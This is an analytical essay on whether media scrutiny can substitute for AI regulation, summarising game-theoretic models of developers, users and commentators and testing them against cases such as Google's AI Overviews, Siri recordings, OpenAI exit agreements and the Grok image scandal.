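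Nobody appears to have rerun the media game on newer models, although *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reran a different cooperation study on successors to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models don't necessarily respond better to incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), another study from Han's circle, tested five of them: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B.

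In their game, six players start with 40 units each and pay into a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, there is a risk p that the players lose everything they have left. An equal share of the target is 20 units, and the group does best by reaching the target when p is above 0.5 and by paying nothing when it is below. When people played the original version, half of the groups reached the target at a risk of 0.9, but none did at 0.1. Four of the five models paid roughly an equal share at every risk above zero, and four also paid at zero risk, where paying is a waste. Three models could usually identify which strategy paid better at a given risk, but they played almost the same way whatever the risk.

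Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered cut Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk from 20.9 units to 0.3, but it still contributed 19.8 units when the risk was just 10%. With this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing a full share at high risk. The media game's prompt contains a similar instruction, so the agents in that game at least had a clear goal.

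Huynh and colleagues also ran the evolutionary analysis that the media experiment left out. They treated each model as a strategy, measured its payoffs in mixed groups and calculated which would spread if players copied those who earned more. In a population of six, Qwen3-235B won. It tended to contribute less than the others in its group, and groups missed the target more often as a result. In a population of 30, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its share, won at moderate and high risk.

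## Whether media scrutiny can stand in for regulation

The case for media scrutiny as soft regulation, meaning pressure through reputation and lost users, rests on four premises:

1. Commentators can discover unsafe development.
2. Accurate advice earns them enough reputation to cover the cost of investigating.
3. Users act on what commentators report.
4. Losing those users costs a developer more than safety does.

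If all four conditions are true, a developer does better by being safe even when regulators do nothing. Balabanova and colleagues conclude that this can happen if investigating isn't too expensive, and they describe it as a possible substitute for formal regulation where none exists yet. They therefore recommend more transparency from institutions and AI systems, so that outsiders can see how developers and regulators behave. The model supports this only in a general way, because it represents the cost of investigation with a single parameter. Anything that lowers that cost helps, but the model can't show which kind of transparency would lower it most.

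### A test without a regulator

The same 18 authors removed the regulator altogether in a companion paper for ALIFE 2025, a conference on artificial life. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, modelled two populations, developers and users. Users choose among four strategies:

| User's strategy | Chance of adopting a safe product | Chance of adopting an unsafe product | Price of information |
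|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt blindly | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Follow free media | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Follow paid media | q | 1 − q | c_i |

Free media don't investigate, so their advice is no better than chance, while paid media investigate and are right with probability q. Neither kind can change its behaviour, so the model assumes that good journalism exists and tests only how users and developers respond to it.

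A user gains b_u = 0.4 from a safe product and loses c_u = 0.8 from an unsafe one. A developer earns b_c = 0.4 whenever someone adopts its product, and making the product safe costs c_c. Only the followers of paid media treat safe and unsafe developers differently. If their share of all users is g, a safe developer earns (q − (1 − q))·b_c·g more from sales than an unsafe one. Safety therefore pays when

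g > c_c / ((2q − 1)·b_c)

If the paid media are right 90% of the time (q = 0.9) and safety costs developers 0.2 (c_c = 0.2), more than 62.5% of users must follow those media for safety to be worthwhile. If safety costs only 0.1, the threshold falls to 31.25%. If safety costs 0.2 and the paid media are right only 70% of the time, the formula gives 125%, so safety wouldn't be worthwhile even if every user followed them.

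At q = 0.9 and c_i = 0.1, users do best by following paid media only when between about 41% and 82% of developers are safe. Below that range, they do better to refuse AI, and above it, they do better to adopt AI without paying for information. Free media are never the best choice, because their followers earn on average half of what blind adopters earn. They therefore do worse than blind adopters when AI is worth adopting and worse than refusers when it isn't.

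This produces a cycle. Paid media reward safe developers, and safe products spread. Users then stop paying for advice they no longer seem to need and adopt everything. Unsafe developers exploit them, which makes the paid media valuable again. A population of safe developers and users who adopt everything is never stable, because any developer can save c_c, the cost of safety, by making an unsafe product.

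The cycle can also fail to start. If every product is unsafe and every user refuses, a single user who tries the paid media loses 0.18 on average: 0.1 for the information and 0.08 from wrong recommendations. A single developer who makes a safe product spends more and still gets no customers. This state of general defection is always stable with realistic parameters, and small differences can decide whether a market falls into it. In one example with c_c = 0.2, the cycle continued when 50% of developers were initially safe, but the market collapsed when 45% were.

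Correia da Fonseca and colleagues then tried 1,172,286 starting states at c_c = 0.1, and 38.6% of them ended in general defection. Cooperation averaged 0.54 across all of them. This figure is the mean of the share of developers who are safe and the share of users who adopt, so a market in which everyone blindly adopts unsafe products would score 0.5. If the markets that ended in general defection scored close to zero, the others must have averaged about 0.88.

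The authors also report that cooperation survives until c_i reaches about 0.35 or c_c about 0.25. The limit for c_i looks too high. Under the paper's payoffs, once c_i exceeds about 0.21, paying for information is never the best choice, however many developers are safe. The discrepancy may arise because the printed growth equations compare each strategy with the population's average but include a factor, (1 − x), that belongs in equations comparing two strategies with each other. If the authors' code has the same factor, it may also have affected the 38.6% and 0.54 figures. It doesn't affect the threshold for g, which follows directly from the payoffs.

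Simulations with 100 users and 50 developers, which don't use those equations, gave a similar picture with less sharp boundaries. The results were also more encouraging, because populations that started in general defection consistently escaped it and reached high levels of cooperation. Mutation and imperfect copying help them escape by letting a losing strategy spread by chance for a while. Real companies may be less willing than simulated developers to make safe products that nobody buys.

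The four-actor game gives a more stable result partly because its users can't adopt products blindly. If they could, blind adoption would have the same payoff as following honest commentators when products were safe, so it could spread by chance. Developers would gain by dropping safety once fewer than one user in eight listened to commentators.

### Can commentators find out?

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues mention three cases in which coverage changed a company's behaviour. In May 2024, Google's AI search answers suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. A social media post about it went viral, newspapers and broadcasters picked up the story, and Google adjusted the feature. In 2019, the Guardian reported that Apple's contractors were listening to private recordings from its voice assistant, Siri. Apple apologised and began asking users for permission. In 2024, the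 news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from criticising the company, and OpenAI removed those clauses.

The cases show that scrutiny can work without a legal penalty, but the paper doesn't report that users left in any of them. The companies may have feared losing users, or worried about staff, investors or future laws. The remedies were also fairly cheap, and a company might resist much longer if it had to delay a major product.

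The problem in the pizza case was easy to discover because anyone could see the answer. Siri's recordings and OpenAI's contracts were internal, and the contracts discouraged the people best placed to talk to journalists from doing so.

Balabanova and her co-authors propose institutional transparency as the remedy for secrecy, but somebody has to make institutions transparent. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examined the social network X's three annual reports under this law. None of them covered Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, although X had built it into its platform. If companies can leave out what they like, journalists who rely on such reports still need a regulator to enforce the disclosure rules.

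Some AI companies have begun to admit outside evaluators voluntarily. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, access similar to that of employees. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Such access should make investigation much cheaper, but the companies decide whom to admit and can redact some of what the evaluators publish.

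### Who pays for the investigation?

In the four-actor game, the media fund investigations through their reputation, while in the companion model users pay for them. Both sources of funding are uncertain. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2026) warns that generative AI is adding to the economic pressure on independent media. Generative AI may therefore make investigations of AI harder to fund.

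Copying is another difficulty, and neither model includes it. In the four-actor game, a commentator who doesn't investigate has to guess, but a real one can wait for someone else's investigation and repeat the result. The copier is right at almost no cost, and the investigator's only advantage is being first. But copying also spreads a finding to people who would never have paid for it, so a few investigators could inform a whole market if someone funded them.

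Outlets may also attract audiences for reasons other than accuracy. According to the companion paper, biased media can be more profitable, and many voices on social media are too enthusiastic or too critical about AI. Outlets also choose which dangers to cover. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 31,252 articles from six countries and used GPT-4o to help find those that reported harmful effects of AI. Right-leaning US outlets most often covered malicious use, while left-leaning ones most often covered social, economic and environmental harm. Across the whole sample, outlets paid less attention to risks in how people interact with AI, such as relying on it too much. Yet these are among the harms to users that commentators in the models are assumed to report.

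Correia da Fonseca and colleagues propose a way to include bias in a later model. Each outlet would begin by trusting or distrusting all developers, and would change its view of a developer only if it discovered the truth, which would happen with a probability d that depends on its spending. A trusting outlet would recommend every safe product and the share 1 − d of unsafe ones that it failed to expose. A distrustful outlet would recommend the share d of safe products that it had confirmed and no unsafe ones. In both cases, the recommendation rate is higher for safe products than for unsafe ones by d. A general slant for or against AI would therefore leave developers' incentives intact, as long as the outlet investigated and its audience stayed. Favouring a particular company, perhaps because it advertises with the outlet or owns it, would do more damage.

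The authors also concede that their simulated users each listen to one outlet, while real users hear from many at once and often get contradictory advice.

### Do users act on what they hear?

Allaham and colleagues cite research suggesting that media portrayals of AI can affect people's willingness to use it. The companion paper cites a finding that links overly optimistic coverage to the adoption of unsafe products. Soft regulation depends on users abandoning a particular product after a well-founded warning, and neither finding shows that they do.

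Opinion polls are a poor substitute for that evidence. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), AP-NORC found that 64% of US adults held that view, while 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) and found more negative than positive views in each. Yet use is growing. *AI on Mobile Skyrockets* (2026) reports surging downloads and revenue for AI apps, based on figures from the research firm Sensor Tower.

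People may dislike where AI is heading and still find a chatbot useful. Even if they stopped using AI, general disapproval wouldn't reward safety. In the companion model, a user who refuses every product doesn't change the difference between a safe developer's income and an unsafe one's, so developers have a reason to be safe only if users distinguish between products.

Chatbot users can switch. According to Fortune (2026), ChatGPT's share of the US app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in a year, while Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. A leading developer can therefore lose market share quickly, though these figures don't show that safety was a reason.

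Users find it harder to leave a feature that is built into another product. Google shows its AI Overviews, short AI-written summaries, above ordinary search results. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that some of them gave misleading health advice. According to TechSpot, one summary included advice for people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts called the opposite of what patients need. Google then removed the summaries for two questions about normal liver test results, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). But IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly reworded questions could still bring them up.

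Media coverage led Google to make only a narrow correction here. Someone who distrusts the summaries can scroll past them and still use Google Search, so Google loses little. Neither model includes a user who can't easily refuse the product, and the authors don't discuss this case.

### Harm to people who are not users

In both models, an unsafe product is worse for the person who adopts it. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their model therefore doesn't cover copyright violations, biased decisions against minorities or political polarisation, and say that including such effects would take a substantially different model.

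From late December 2025, X users increasingly asked Grok to undress people in photographs. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour from Grok's account over one 24-hour period. Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The images were easy to find because they were public, and coverage was intense and worldwide. But the victims were the people in the pictures, while the users were getting what they had asked for.

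Grok's share of the US chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). An analyst it quoted suspected that promotion on X was the main reason, and Grok might have grown faster without the scandal. Still, xAI did not suffer a mass loss of users. The coverage may even have advertised the feature, since downloads surged just as the news broke (Kantrowitz, 2026).

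Social Media Today reports that downloads of the Grok app later fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April. By then X had restricted some of Grok's functions to paying users. The order of events suggests that some users left because the company had limited the tool, which would make safety more expensive for xAI. In the models, by contrast, warnings lead users to leave unsafe products for safe ones.

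X responded to the outcry, but only in part. After it announced curbs, nine reporters tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). The chatbot still sometimes made sexualized images, even when the reporters told it the people shown had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images remained on the service.

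People harmed by a product they don't use can't punish its developer by giving it up, so they need the law or the help of others. In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Correia da Fonseca and colleagues write that enforcement, mainly by governments, is necessary "to ensure safety under all circumstances", and they plan to combine it with media oversight in later models.

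Media coverage of Grok helped to prompt formal regulatory action. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 12 January, following widespread reports about the chatbot. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to have a site blocked. However, Ofcom has been slow. Its case was still open in October, and the European Commission's investigation was unfinished in December, when an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect.

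Ofcom has already used its legal powers to demand information from X and found a flaw that the coverage had not revealed. Some accounts without age verification could open pornography meant only for adults. The flaw had no direct connection with the reports about Grok, and X fixed it as soon as Ofcom raised it.
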